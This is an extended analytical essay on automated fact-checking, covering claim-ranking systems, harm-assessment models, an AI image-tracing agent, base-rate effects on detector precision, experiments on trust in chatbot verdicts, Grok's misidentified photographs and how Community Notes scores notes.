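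For the ranking, SciClops links the terms that appear together in a claim, such as "autism" and "vaccines", and gives each link a weight:

weight = 0.4 × popularity + 0.6 × (1 − reputation)

Both quantities run from 0 to 1. Popularity comes from likes and reposts, and reputation comes from an American advocacy group's scores for news outlets. A claim with a popularity of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.80 if its outlet has a reputation of 0.2, but only 0.38 if the outlet's reputation is 0.9. The formula gives high priority to popular claims from dubious sites, but low priority to a mistake that respected newspapers are spreading.

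Smeros and colleagues tested the system on the 40 health claims it ranked highest. Two experts rated each claim on a scale from "highly invalid" to "highly valid", and could revise their ratings after seeing each other's. Their average rating served as ground truth. Crowd workers then rated the same claims with different amounts of help. The table shows how far each group's ratings typically were from the experts' average, in steps on the scale. It uses the root mean square error, which gives large errors more weight.

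| Who or what rated the claims | Distance from the experts' average |
|---|---|
| Non-experts who saw only the claim | 1.91 |
| Non-experts who also saw the source article | 1.73 |
| Non-experts with the full SciClops context | 1.54 |
| ClaimBuster, an automated system | 1.74 |
| Google Fact Check Explorer | 2.79 |

Google's tool did badly mainly because it searches existing fact-checks, which covered only 20% of the claims. Both commercial systems are also older than today's language models, so their scores don't measure what machines can do now.

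The full context helped, but a large gap remained. Smeros and colleagues compare the non-experts' error of 1.54 with a figure of 1.02 for the experts and conclude that the non-experts' error was only 50% greater. But if 1.02 is the distance between the two experts, each was 0.51 from their average, and the non-experts' error was about three times as large. That comparison is biased in the experts' favor, since their own ratings make up the average. Even so, the two experts typically differed by about one step, although they could see each other's answers.

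Two of the claims contradicted each other. CNN had reported that marijuana does not treat post-traumatic stress disorder, while Men's Journal had reported that it can help. Non-experts who saw only the source articles rated both claims valid. Those with the full context rated the Men's Journal claim highly invalid, which matched the experts' verdict. Smeros and colleagues attribute the lower rating to a psychiatry paper whose title, in their view, debunks the claim.

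The title says that marijuana use "is associated with" worse symptoms in patients with the disorder. Marijuana might have made those patients worse, or patients with worse symptoms might have been more likely to use it. A scientist would check how the researchers tried to separate these explanations before treating the paper as a refutation. The participants may have reached the experts' answer for a reason an expert would reject.

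Some fact-checking organisations bring in scientists to help check scientific claims. Science Feedback, for example, works with researchers and, according to Smeros and colleagues, built a peer-review system for such claims. Scientists also review whole bodies of research, which helps when single studies conflict. In *False and Misleading Information*, for instance, Baird, Zhang and colleagues (2026) summarised and mapped the evidence on misinformation for the British government's science office. Their team included psychologists, computer scientists and public health researchers.

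### Deciding which falsehoods matter

Fact-checkers also have to judge which false claims are worth their time. AI-generated content now makes up nearly a quarter of what the British charity Full Fact checks, according to its *What's the harm?* (2026). That figure measures volume rather than harm, and a fake that many people see may have no consequences.

Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a study with the University of Westminster, assessed 112 AI-made or AI-altered items that had circulated in Britain between January 2025 and March 2026. The researchers judged 94 of them substantively false or misleading, and the other 18 only narrowly inaccurate. Only 46 of the 112 had a substantive potential to cause or contribute to specific harms, such as vigilante violence, financial loss or damage to health, while the other 66 had little or none.

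The researchers used a model by Peter Cunliffe-Jones, founder of the fact-checking organisation Africa Check. CAMRI's *Trial finds predictive model helps fact-checkers identify false claims* describes the model's three questions: whether the claim, if believed, would leave people with a substantively false understanding, whether enough people believe it to cause the harm in question, and whether those people have the ability and motivation to act on it.

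The number of people who must believe a falsehood before it does harm depends on the kind of harm. A false claim about a medicine can hurt someone if a single patient believes it, whereas thousands of voters may have to believe a falsehood before it changes an election result. A fake picture of Earth from space might fool millions without giving any of them a reason to act.

These figures are forecasts of the harm the items could do, not a count of the harm they did. In a 2024 trial, Africa Check, the news agency AFP and Full Fact applied the same model to 100 false claims. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who studied the trial found that the model helped fact-checkers quickly set aside inconsequential claims, but that different people would struggle to apply it consistently. They recommended keeping records of every claim, including those judged harmless, so that someone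 could test the predictions later. Full Fact has an interest in showing that misinformation matters, although in this study it found most of the items fairly harmless.

The sample was not random, so the 41% with potential for harm is not a rate for all AI fakes. Other evidence also suggests that many are trivial. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2025) compared posts from a set of 91,452 that Community Notes users had flagged as misleading, and found that the AI-generated ones were more often about entertaining subjects.

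Concentrating on AI fakes could also distract fact-checkers from misleading uses of genuine information. Full Fact has warned that these are more common than outright fabrication, according to Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026).

A language model could apply Cunliffe-Jones's questions to every claim it found, perhaps more consistently than a group of fact-checkers. But someone must decide how much potential harm justifies intervening. The Online Information Advisory Committee (2026), which advises the British regulator Ofcom, wants to focus on specific harms to specific people, and suggests that overreacting to misinformation may be a greater threat than misinformation itself. Someone could agree with the committee about the likely harms and still disagree about when to intervene, because they value free expression differently.

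### Eighty-two photographs overnight

Much of the work described so far is finding existing evidence, and Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher, thinks machines will soon take over most of it. In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Caulfield (2026) describes building an agent, a system in which a language model carries out a long series of steps without supervision. Caulfield had worked on automated fact-checkers for eight years, but built this one in about a month and tuned it on a couple of hundred examples. In November 2026, Caulfield ran it overnight on 82 new photographs from X, some authentic and some fake, and it had nearly finished by morning.

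One picture supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children buying the video game San Andreas in 2004. The agent found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also spotted Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them and found the publisher's announcement that the Xbox version would not reach North American shops until June 2005.

Another showed the wrestler and actor John Cena in a red floral dress. The agent traced it to a 2023 press photograph from a film set in Melbourne by matching the paper in Cena's hand, a truck's taillight and the pattern on a wall in both images. In the original, Cena wore a black T-shirt and a checked miniskirt. The agent also reported the miniskirt, whereas a careless checker might have said that Cena had never worn women's clothes.

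A third post claimed that John F. Kennedy's back brace had caused his death. The agent could not read SynthID, an invisible watermark in images from some AI systems, so Caulfield checked the picture for it. The check took about thirty seconds and showed that AI had made or altered the image. The report then distinguished the fake picture from the fact that Kennedy wore a brace. It cited a published review of his medical records for the point that the brace's role in the assassination is disputed.

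Caulfield calls the results "far beyond what even one person in a thousand could do" and says the agent saves hours, though its work "requires human validation". Caulfield predicts that by the middle of 2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a largely automated process that handles claims in batches. Caulfield expects the profession to continue to thrive and society to finally have a tool that can keep up with the amount of junk online.

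This seriously challenges the view that tracing a picture needs a trained person. The chatbots in Full Fact's trial often failed to trace pictures, but they were general-purpose models and were given links to posts. A specialised agent that can examine the image and search for hours may do much better. Its reports also include much of what Warren and colleagues' interviewees asked for, such as links, specific visual details and statements of what remains unknown.

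The agent's reliability is unclear. Caulfield built it and judged the results, and gives no error rate for the 82 checks. The published examples are ones that impressed Caulfield. The method may also work especially well on altered photographs, because the original is often online, but a photograph of a street an hour after an explosion may have no earlier version to find.

The agent's successes also depended on people's work, namely an interview, a company announcement, a press photograph and a medical review. Caulfield writes that many of the other checks reused older fact-checks, as human fact-checkers also do. The agent could take over most of the fact-checker's search, but it would still depend on the reporter who interviewed Gomez and the photographer in Melbourne, neither of whom was trying to check a fact.

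### What agents could take over

An AI agent can now do at least part of the work of searching for earlier fact-checks, comparing images and drafting a report. Language models could also take over much of the work of judging a study's design from its published text. An agent could even do some original reporting, such as emailing a statistics office, filing a request for public records or asking an expert whether a number is realistic. If the expert replied, the agent would have evidence it could not have found by searching.

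Some obstacles to automated fact-checking come from limited access to sources. DiResta (2026), who built a system that writes Community Notes about American election rumours, reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that "many websites hate bots". Many scientific papers are also behind paywalls. Publishers control these barriers and could remove or tighten them at any time. Being present at an event is harder to arrange by policy, since even a camera helps only if someone has put it in the right place.

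Other evidence exists only because a person agreed to provide it. The BMJ's investigation of the Pfizer vaccine trial relied on allegations by a former regional director at the contractor. Such sources risk their careers and choose whom to trust. Some might find it easier to confide in software than in a reporter, but they would still want to know who could read the conversation and who would protect them. Medical research also requires consent. An AI agent could design a trial of marijuana for post-traumatic stress disorder and analyse the results, but patients would have to agree to take part, and a doctor would have to be responsible for their safety.

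This kind of consent depends on someone being accountable, and so does trust in the published verdict. *Who answers for an AI journalist?* (Tameez, 2026) quotes a complaint that "nobody in the room has a name on the door" from an article about "Dr." Aria Bloom, a fictional reporter. Bloom's publisher has since dropped the doctorate and renamed her an AI Research Agent. A reader who found a mistake in one of her stories could not ask her how she had checked it.

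A fact-checking service needs to last as well as have a named founder, because it cannot hear appeals or correct old verdicts once it has closed. Parmar (2026), in *The Peter Thiel Ally Who Helped Kill Gawker Wanted to Save Journalism*, reports that Aron D'Souza launched Objection AI, with Thiel's backing, to judge claims in the media, and that its site then went offline.

An editor who takes responsibility for an AI agent's research would need to open its sources. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees said she would do this with any AI fact-check. If the agent had interviewed a witness, the editor would also need a recording and a way to contact the witness if they later denied their statement.

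## Rare falsehoods, false alarms and the harm done by trusted verdicts

An editor who takes responsibility for a machine's verdicts needs to know how many of them will be wrong. That depends on how much of the material is false as well as on the system's accuracy. Critics of automated detection argue that false news is so rare that even a very accurate system will raise mostly false alarms, and that people will believe these false alarms.

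### One system at two base rates

Suppose a system with a recall of r judges N items, of which a share b (the base rate) are false. Call its false-positive rate f, meaning the share of true items that it wrongly flags. The system will flag r × b × N false items and f × (1 − b) × N true ones. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and N cancels out:

precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

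Suppose 1% of a million items are false, and a system correctly classifies 95% of the false items and 95% of the true ones. Then r is 0.95, f is 0.05 and b is 0.01.

| | Really false | Really true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,500 | 49,500 | 59,000 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 940,500 | 941,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,500 of the 59,000 flags, or 16%, are right. True items outnumber false ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging 5% of the true items produces many more flags than correctly flagging 95% of the false ones. If half the items were false, the same system would flag 475,000 false items and 25,000 true ones, and 95% of its flags would be right.

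The same result is easier to see in odds:

odds that a flagged item is false = (r / f) × (b / (1 − b))

Here r / f is 19, so a flag multiplies the odds that an item is false by 19. Odds of 1 to 99 become 19 to 99, a 16% chance. Even odds become 19 to 1, a 95% chance.

Even if the system caught every falsehood, its precision at the 1% base rate would rise only to 17%. For 90% of its flags to be right, it would have to wrongly flag only about one true item in 940, instead of one in 20.

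A system can therefore fail as a filter on everything a platform carries and still work well on posts that somebody already doubts. *Fact-check?* reports that Grok judged about half of the posts X users asked it to verify to be true, so the base rate there is close to 50%. But doubted posts may be harder to judge than ordinary ones, in which case the 95% would not hold for them. Datasets like ISOT, in which half the stories are false, have the same favourable base rate, so precision measured on them is a poor guide to precision on a whole platform.

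Checking flagged items a second time can also help, because false items are more common among them. In the example, 16% of the 59,000 flagged items are false. If a second system with the same error rates checked only the flagged items, and its mistakes were independent of the first system's, 78% of its flags would be right. Two language models trained on similar text probably share many mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

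Only the system's "false" verdicts have low precision. Across all its verdicts, it is right 95% of the time at any base rate, and 99.9% of the items it labels "true" are true. But a reader who believed every item would be right 99% of the time without it.

### How common false news is

Published estimates of the base rate run from well under 1% to more than 40%, mostly because researchers count different things.

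At the low end of the estimates, Duncan Watts of the University of Pennsylvania and other researchers found that Americans spent 0.15% of their media time on fake news, according to New Scientist's *There probably isn’t as much fake news in the media*. That media time includes films and games, and only about 14% of it goes to news of any kind. Watts (2021) estimates that fake news makes up 1% of news consumption, which is the base rate in the example above.

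The study, *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem*, defined fake news consumption as time spent on any of 98 websites identified as sources of fake news. This outlet-level approach, which Lazer and colleagues recommended, counts accurate articles on those sites as fake news and leaves out misleading stories published elsewhere. The study also dates from 2020, before people could easily make convincing fakes with AI.

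Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) gives much higher figures. The organisation and its partners collected about 3.3 million posts from six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain during October 2025. They sampled 500 posts per platform and country, with each post's chance of selection proportional to its views. Professional fact-checkers then labelled the sample. About 25% of the TikTok posts sampled contained false or misleading claims, compared with 1% of the LinkedIn posts. Including abusive posts and posts that reinforce a false narrative without stating an outright falsehood raises the TikTok figure to 43%.

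These shares describe posts on five topics, not everything people see on the platforms. Science Feedback searched for posts on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics, topics it chose partly because they attract misinformation. Half the search terms were either ambiguous, such as "vaccine side effects", or typical of misleading posts, such as "climate scam". If those topics made up a tenth of what TikTok users watch and everything else were accurate, the overall share would be 2.5%.

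The table shows how the example system would perform at each of these base rates, treating shares of time or views as if they were shares of items.

| Material | False or misleading | Flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|
| All American media time | 0.15% | 3% |
| American news consumption | 1% | 16% |
| LinkedIn, risky topics | 1% | 16% |
| Instagram, risky topics | 8% | 62% |
| YouTube, risky topics | 12% | 72% |
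| TikTok, risky topics | 25% | 86% |
| TikTok, with abusive and borderline posts | 43% | 93% |

A platform could therefore greatly reduce false alarms by using a detector only on popular videos about health or war. The last row is too optimistic, however, because a broader definition of misinformation raises the base rate but also adds borderline posts that fact-checkers disagree about, and no system is likely to be right about 95% of those.

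### What wrong verdicts do

False alarms do the most obvious damage when a platform removes or hides a true report, because readers lose the information and the publisher loses its audience. Aïmeur and colleagues worry most about minority and dissenting views, and about people whose writing style resembles that of past offenders. If the training labels are politically skewed, one side will also suffer more false alarms. Psychologists have found that a mistaken warning label also does harm by lowering trust in accurate content, which they call the tainted truth effect.

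The opposite mistake is to endorse a falsehood. When a system calls a false post true, it gives the post some authority, whereas a post it merely misses can spread as it did before. Aïmeur and colleagues point out that a detector can score well overall by catching most political falsehoods while missing the rarer medical ones that do particular harm to vulnerable people.

Labels also affect posts that don't have one. In an experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, labelling some false headlines made the unlabelled ones seem more accurate, apparently because people assumed that somebody had checked them. This "implied truth" effect is mainly a problem when a system finds few of the falsehoods, so automation could reduce the harm. In the example above, only 500 false items remain among the 941,000 without a flag. If overworked fact-checkers labelled only 5% of the false items, 9,500 would remain.

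Warnings may also make people distrust news in general. *Fact-check?* cites survey experiments in which fact-checks, media literacy lessons and coverage of misinformation made people less likely to believe false information, but also made factual information seem less credible. Suppose a campaign lowers belief in false items by ten percentage points and belief in true ones by one point. If someone saw each of the million items in the example once, the campaign would prevent belief in 1,000 false items but also in 9,900 true ones. These numbers are invented, and a false belief may do far more harm than a missed true one. But a campaign that looks successful in an experiment with equal numbers of true and false items could do much worse on an ordinary news feed, where false items are rare.

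A final harm can occur even if every verdict is correct. Whoever configures a widely used checker decides which sources count as trustworthy and how much evidence a verdict requires, and could "gain disproportionate influence over public discourse". *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) quotes that phrase from other researchers. Aïmeur and colleagues imagine a government using a detector with more than 95% accuracy to censor the opposition. Higher accuracy would not prevent such censorship. Outside testing could at least expose a biased checker, but Full Fact, which is developing such a test, says no independent body systematically evaluates AI services in the public interest.

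### An experiment with ChatGPT 3.5

These harms depend on people believing the verdicts. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested whether they do in a randomised experiment, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*. The 2,159 participants matched the American population on gender, age, race, education and party. All saw the same 40 political headlines, half true and half false, with equal numbers favourable to each party. One group said whether they believed each headline, and another whether they would share it on social media.

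Within each group, one set of participants saw only the headlines. A second set also saw ChatGPT 3.5's answer on whether each headline was likely to be true, and a third could click a button to see it. A fourth set saw fact-checks written by a person. The table shows ChatGPT's answers.

| | Called true | Unsure | Called false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

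DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. Seeing ChatGPT's answers did not improve discernment, which fell by 4.5 percentage points, a difference small enough to be chance. The human fact-checks raised it by 18 points, mostly because people believed more of the true headlines.

The average change was small, but the effects on some headlines were larger. When ChatGPT labeled a true headline false, belief in it fell by 12.8 points. When ChatGPT gave an uncertain answer about a false headline, belief in it rose by 9.1 points and willingness to share it rose by 9.8. People were also 11.1 points more willing to share true headlines that ChatGPT labeled true. But these results come from only nine headlines: four true ones labeled false, two false ones that got uncertain answers, and three true ones labeled true.

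Participants who could choose whether to see ChatGPT's answers looked at them for slightly more than half of the headlines. When ChatGPT had correctly identified a headline as false, participants who looked at its answer were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than those who didn't look. The answers did not necessarily cause this difference, because people may have looked mainly at answers about headlines they already believed, and then ignored them.

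The experiment is also a poor test of whether people respond better to human fact-checkers than to AI. Every human fact-check was correct, opened with a clear verdict and commented on the publisher's reputation, whereas ChatGPT was vague about most of the true headlines. The researchers also added the human fact-checks in 2024, a year after the other conditions, and did not tell participants that a person had written them.

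ChatGPT 3.5 is now very old, and in this experiment it could not search the web. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reused the data and counted "unsure" as wrong, puts the model's accuracy at 52%. That figure doesn't measure how well current systems check news. The evidence about how people react to a wrong or hesitant answer is more relevant today, because it depends less on the model.

### Newer chatbots and other tests of trust

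The closest later test using a modern system is by He and colleagues, who built two chatbots on GPT-5.1 with web search. They limited one to left-leaning news outlets and the other to right-leaning ones, and told both to cite fact-checking sites where possible. In two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, asked a chatbot about each headline, and then rated their trust again. The chatbots gave the right verdict on 80% to 91% of headlines, depending on the chatbot, the experiment and whether the headline was true.

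The table shows the average change in trust, in points on the scale.

| Headline and verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True, called unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False, called unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Unlike ChatGPT 3.5, these chatbots helped, because they were usually right and gave clear verdicts. But a wrong verdict lowered trust in a true headline about as much as a right one raised it. Wrong verdicts on false headlines misled people less. Inconclusive answers lowered trust in false headlines, the reverse of what DeVerna and colleagues found, so it is still unclear how people will react when a system can't reach a verdict.

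No group rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change may come from being asked again. That can't explain most of it, because trust moved in opposite directions after verdicts of "true" and "false".

The chatbots' politics made surprisingly little difference to their influence. Given the choice, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. But when participants had to use both, their trust moved in the direction of the verdict even if the chatbot's politics were opposed to their own. This helps when the verdict is correct, but it also means that users' politics give them little protection from a chatbot configured to mislead them.

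In *User Perceptions of Automatic Fake News Detection*, Tafur and Sarkar (2023) studied what happens when a detector is often wrong. They showed 40 crowd workers 40 short news items, half of them fake. A simulated detector with 70% accuracy labelled half of the 40 items as real or fake. The table shows how often the participants judged the items correctly.

| | Fake items | Real items | All |
|---|---|---|---|
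| No label | 63.0% | 58.0% | 60.5% |
| Any label | 75.3% | 60.8% | 68.0% |
| Correct label | 85.7% | 72.1% | 78.9% |
| Incorrect label | 50.8% | 34.2% | 42.5% |

The detector helped participants overall, but their accuracy with it (68%) was slightly lower than the detector's own (70%), because they accepted some of its wrong labels and rejected some of its correct ones. They did worst on real items labelled "fake", which they judged correctly only 34% of the time.

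Most of the improvement came on fake items, so its size also depends on the base rate. If only 1% of the items had been fake and people had behaved the same way, the overall gain would have been about 3 percentage points instead of 7.5. But people would probably behave differently if fakes were that rare. Without labels, these participants rejected 42% of the real items, and few readers reject that much of the real news they see.

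People seem to trust human fact-checkers about as much as AI. In a study led by Penn State researchers, 291 Americans saw six headlines in simulated social media posts, some with a fact-check attributed to AI and some with one attributed to people. *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026) reports that participants considered AI objective but lacking judgement, and that these views cancelled each other out. They trusted AI more to spot suspicious wording and people more to piece together evidence from several sources.

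These expectations fit the old news classifiers better than they fit evidence-based checkers, which do compare sources. S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, thinks AI can already sift such evidence more efficiently than people, "despite what people think". The participants also preferred verdicts with some explanation to those with none, but in practice users may get little explanation. *Fact-check?* found that only 30.4% of Grok's answers to verification requests named a source or gave a link, while most of the rest referred vaguely to unnamed reports or searches.

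### Notre-Dame, Gaza and Whitehall

On 15 April 2019, news organisations streamed the fire at Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris live on YouTube. Below several of the streams, YouTube displayed an extract from the Encyclopedia Britannica about the September 11 attacks. The company had introduced such panels the year before to counter conspiracy theories, and its software had apparently mistaken the smoke in Paris for footage from 2001 (Bergen, 2019, *YouTube Served Notre-Dame Livestreams With Text About 9/11 Terrorism Attacks*).

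BuzzFeed News found the panel on at least three streams from major news outlets and saw it disappear from each after several minutes. YouTube told Fox News that its systems "sometimes make the wrong call" and that it was turning the panels off for streams of the fire. Nobody seems to have measured the effect on viewers, but *YouTube’s Notre Dame-9/11 flub highlights AI’s blind spots*, in The Times of Israel, suggested that the panel might have encouraged speculation about who had started the fire.

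This false alarm about genuine footage shows how a feature meant to be harmless can mislead. The panel gave no verdict, and everything in it could have been accurate, but its position under a burning cathedral suggested terrorism. Nieman Lab listed other videos that wrongly carried the same panel, including a rocket launch and a stream of music for studying.

Grok's mistakes have been more like verdicts. In August 2025, Aymeric Caron, a French member of parliament, posted a photograph of a starving girl in Gaza. Grok identified it as a 2018 photograph of a seven-year-old in Yemen. It actually showed nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas in Gaza City on 2 August 2025, according to Al-Monitor (2025). Users shared Grok's answer widely, and Caron was accused of spreading disinformation.

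The following month, London's Metropolitan Police posted a video of a crowd trying to break into a closed-off area of Whitehall during a "Unite the Kingdom" rally on 13 September. When a user asked where the footage came from, Grok replied that it appeared to show an anti-lockdown protest in Trafalgar Square on 26 September 2020. Full Fact's *No, a Met Police video of the ‘Unite the Kingdom’ rally* (2025) found the same claim in widely shared posts. The police replied the next day with a labelled comparison of the location, and a statue visible in the video confirms that it was filmed in Whitehall.

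Grok had correctly identified the footage many times in other replies, and it later corrected the mistake in a reply to one user. But a correction in one reply doesn't reach everyone who saw the original. Aïmeur and colleagues argue that when a system labels a story true and later reverses the verdict, it should inform the users who saw the first one. The same reasoning applies to a true story labeled false. Unlike a newspaper, a platform with records of who saw each reply could notify those users automatically.

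These cases prove that such errors happen and that people act on them, but they don't show how often, because reporters write about a chatbot's failures much more than about its routine correct answers. And most errors in Full Fact's own chatbot trial were of the opposite kind, with chatbots accepting fake or wrongly captioned material as genuine.

### People err too, and falsehoods have costs

Defenders of automation can reply that critics hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. Without help, participants in Tafur and Sarkar's study were right 60.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. According to a meta-analysis cited in *Fact-check?*, which covered 67 articles reporting experiments, people were worse at recognising true news than false news. Readers therefore raise many false alarms too, and a checker that confirms true stories could correct some of them. Professional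 fact-checkers do better than ordinary readers, but they cannot check most posts.

Leaving falsehoods alone also does harm, and a platform that refused to use any detector until it was perfect would be choosing to accept that harm. Aïmeur and colleagues cite research showing that false news can keep influencing people after a retraction. Health claims made up about 43% of the false or misleading posts that Science Feedback found, and some were AI-generated videos of fictitious doctors. Only 16.5% of the AI-generated misinformation was visibly labelled as synthetic. On X, accounts that repeatedly posted misinformation got around ten times as much engagement per post as credible accounts with a similar following.

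This reply is a convincing answer to a demand for zero errors, but it doesn't justify every use of a detector, because a single system's mistakes can be much more widespread than an individual's. When a thousand readers judge a photograph for themselves, some will probably disagree with the others and argue about it, but if they all ask the same chatbot, they may all get the same wrong answer from a source that many consider objective.

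### Removal, label or prompt

How many errors are acceptable depends on what happens to a flagged item. Let p be the probability that the item is false. Let B be the benefit of acting on a false item, and C the harm of acting on a true one. Acting does more good than harm on average if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as:

p > C / (B + C)

The table applies this to three possible actions. The ratios are invented for illustration.

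| Action | Harm of a mistake, C / B | Flags that must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the item | 49 | 98% |
| Label it false | 4 | 80% |
| Prompt someone to check it | 1/9 | 10% |

With these ratios, if 1% of items were false, the system from the start of the section could only prompt people to check items, because just 16% of its flags would be right. If half were false, 95% of its flags would be right, so it could label items but not remove them. The worst way to use it would be to scan everything and remove whatever it flags.

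The threshold also depends on the claim. A lower probability might justify a label or even removal for a post that tells diabetics to stop taking insulin, but not for a fake celebrity photograph. An appeal process lowers C because it lets a platform undo mistakes, but a news report restored a week later has lost most of its value.

A prompt to check is the option that does the least harm when it is wrong, but it can still do harm. In the million-item example, users would see a prompt on nearly 6% of items, and five in six of those items would be true. Users might learn to ignore the prompts or start to doubt everything. The YouTube panel shows that even background information can mislead when it appears in the wrong place.

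Prompts can also be less effective than verdicts. In *Keep talking and nobody decides*, Mortaga, Sieger and colleagues had 99 people in Germany judge posts with the help of two chatbots based on GPT-3.5. One opened by stating whether the post contained misinformation and how certain this was. The other said only that there were many different opinions about the post, and offered to help. People were right 82% of the time with the first chatbot and 76% with the second, even though they sent the second one more messages.

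Mortaga and colleagues didn't separate the effects of right and wrong verdicts, so their result mainly supports stating a verdict when the system is reliable. Tafur and Sarkar's results suggest more caution with a less reliable system, because wrong "fake" labels made participants much worse at recognising real items.

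## Dividing the work between people and machines

Companies and researchers often respond to worries about wrong verdicts by promising to keep a "human in the loop". Checking a claim involves at least five jobs: selecting the claim, researching it, drafting an explanation, deciding on the verdict, and correcting the verdict if it proves wrong. The phrase "human in the loop" means little on its own because a system could leave a person any one of these jobs and still fit the description.

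Research papers have often been vague about which tasks people would do and which machines would do. *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts* (Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos, 2023) examined how 100 highly cited papers explained the purpose of their systems. The explanation was vague in 56% of them, such as a promise to identify misinformation without mentioning what would happen to it next. About 22% proposed to automate the whole process, and 18% to help journalists write fact-checks. Of the papers that aimed to replace fact-checkers, 81% relied on classification and only 31% included a search for evidence.

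The table shows who does each job in five possible arrangements.

| Arrangement | Selects | Researches | Drafts | Decides | Corrects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine triage | Machine, then editor | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Matching to past fact-checks | Machine | Earlier fact-checker | Earlier fact-checker | Machine or editor picks the match | Earlier fact-checker |
| Machine draft with approval | Person or machine | Machine | Machine | Person | Person |
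| Crowd rating of machine drafts | Users and machine | Machine | Machine | Volunteer raters | Volunteer raters |
| Human audit of samples | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Auditor, for the sample |

With machine triage, people still do most of the work. With an audit, most verdicts reach the public before anyone has looked at them.

### Duke's live fact-checks

Squash, the Duke Reporters' Lab's system for matching live speeches to existing fact-checks, originally displayed its matches on viewers' screens without an editor's approval. The lab's directors, Bill Adair and Mark Stencel, admitted in Nieman Lab's *A lesson in automated journalism* (2020) that some matches were "comically bad". A claim by Donald Trump about space travel, for example, might bring up a fact-check about the bureaucracy of building a road. Even an accurate fact-check could mislead viewers this way, as YouTube's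 panel did under footage of the Notre-Dame fire.

The lab responded by building Gardener, a tool that suggests matches and lets a person decide which ones to show. Adair and Stencel called the early results promising but gave no error rates.

The lab also added a person to a second product, this time because fact-checkers often ignored it. Every day, the lab's software picked claims from cable news and Twitter and emailed them to fact-checkers. The emails always looked the same and included statements by news presenters, which fact-checkers had little interest in checking. In September 2019 the lab hired a student, Andrew Donohue, to choose the best claims and write a livelier email. His first email highlighted a tweet in which Joe Biden's campaign said the Obama administration had ended workplace immigration raids. PolitiFact checked the claim and rated it Half True.

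Squash needed a person to prevent mistakes, and the emails needed one to get journalists to read them. Today's language models would probably make far fewer bad matches and could write a better email, so neither case shows that a person is still necessary. Gardener is still a sensible design, though, because rejecting a bad match takes much less work than writing a fact-check.

In a newer arrangement, the machine also does the research and drafting. The system DiResta built looks for requests for Community Notes about American elections. Several language models then choose posts, find evidence, draft notes and check each other's work. DiResta approves each note before the system submits it, because the system is at an early stage and "sometimes a bit janky". Since many government websites block bots, the system often has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish what an election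 official has already said.

### How Community Notes scores a note

Once DiResta has approved a note, X's volunteers decide whether the public will see it. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, explains the main scoring method, which works roughly as follows:

1. Volunteers rate the note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0.
2. Every hour, a program fits a model to the ratings of about 3 million notes by about 1.5 million people. The model estimates how generous each rater is, how helpful each note is, and a "viewpoint" for each rater and note.
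3. X displays the note if its helpfulness score is at least 0.40, its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it meets some further conditions.
4. The note's status can change until two weeks after somebody wrote it, and then it locks.

The model predicts each rating with this equation:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

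The program infers people's viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom, without any data on their politics. In practice, negative viewpoint scores correspond to the left and positive ones to the right.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a right-leaning rater has a viewpoint of +0.7, a left-leaning rater has a viewpoint of −0.7, and the overall average plus each rater's generosity comes to 0.3. Only the right-leaning rater finds a note helpful. The model can fit these ratings by giving the note a viewpoint of 0.9 and a helpfulness score of only 0.1. It then predicts 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.63 = 1.03 for the right-leaning rater and 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.63 = −0.23 for the left-leaning one, close to their real ratings of 1 and 0. If both had found the note helpful, the model could have given it a viewpoint of 0 and a helpfulness score of 0.6, predicting 0.9 for each. Praise from one side therefore does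 little for a note's helpfulness score, because the model can attribute it to the note's viewpoint instead.

The program also holds back notes that have few ratings:

helpfulness score = average support × number of ratings / (number of ratings + 9)

Average support is how much higher people rated the note, on average, than their generosity and viewpoint would predict. The 9 is equivalent to adding nine ratings with no support. A note with an average support of 0.6 needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40, while one with 0.5 needs 36.

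This keeps X from displaying a note because of a few lucky or coordinated ratings, but it also leaves many well-liked notes unseen. Laprevotte found 529,847 notes that met the main method's other conditions but fell short of 0.40. About a third would have passed with more ratings like those they already had. Among the older notes in that third, 44% received no further ratings from established raters after the first day. Since late 2025, X has also used a second scoring method that can display notes with fewer ratings.

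The score shows whether people who usually disagree with each other found a note helpful. None of these calculations measures accuracy. DiResta describes claims that officials were rigging the count against Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement disputed the claims, and people and AI systems submitted notes, but no note got enough agreement for X to display it.

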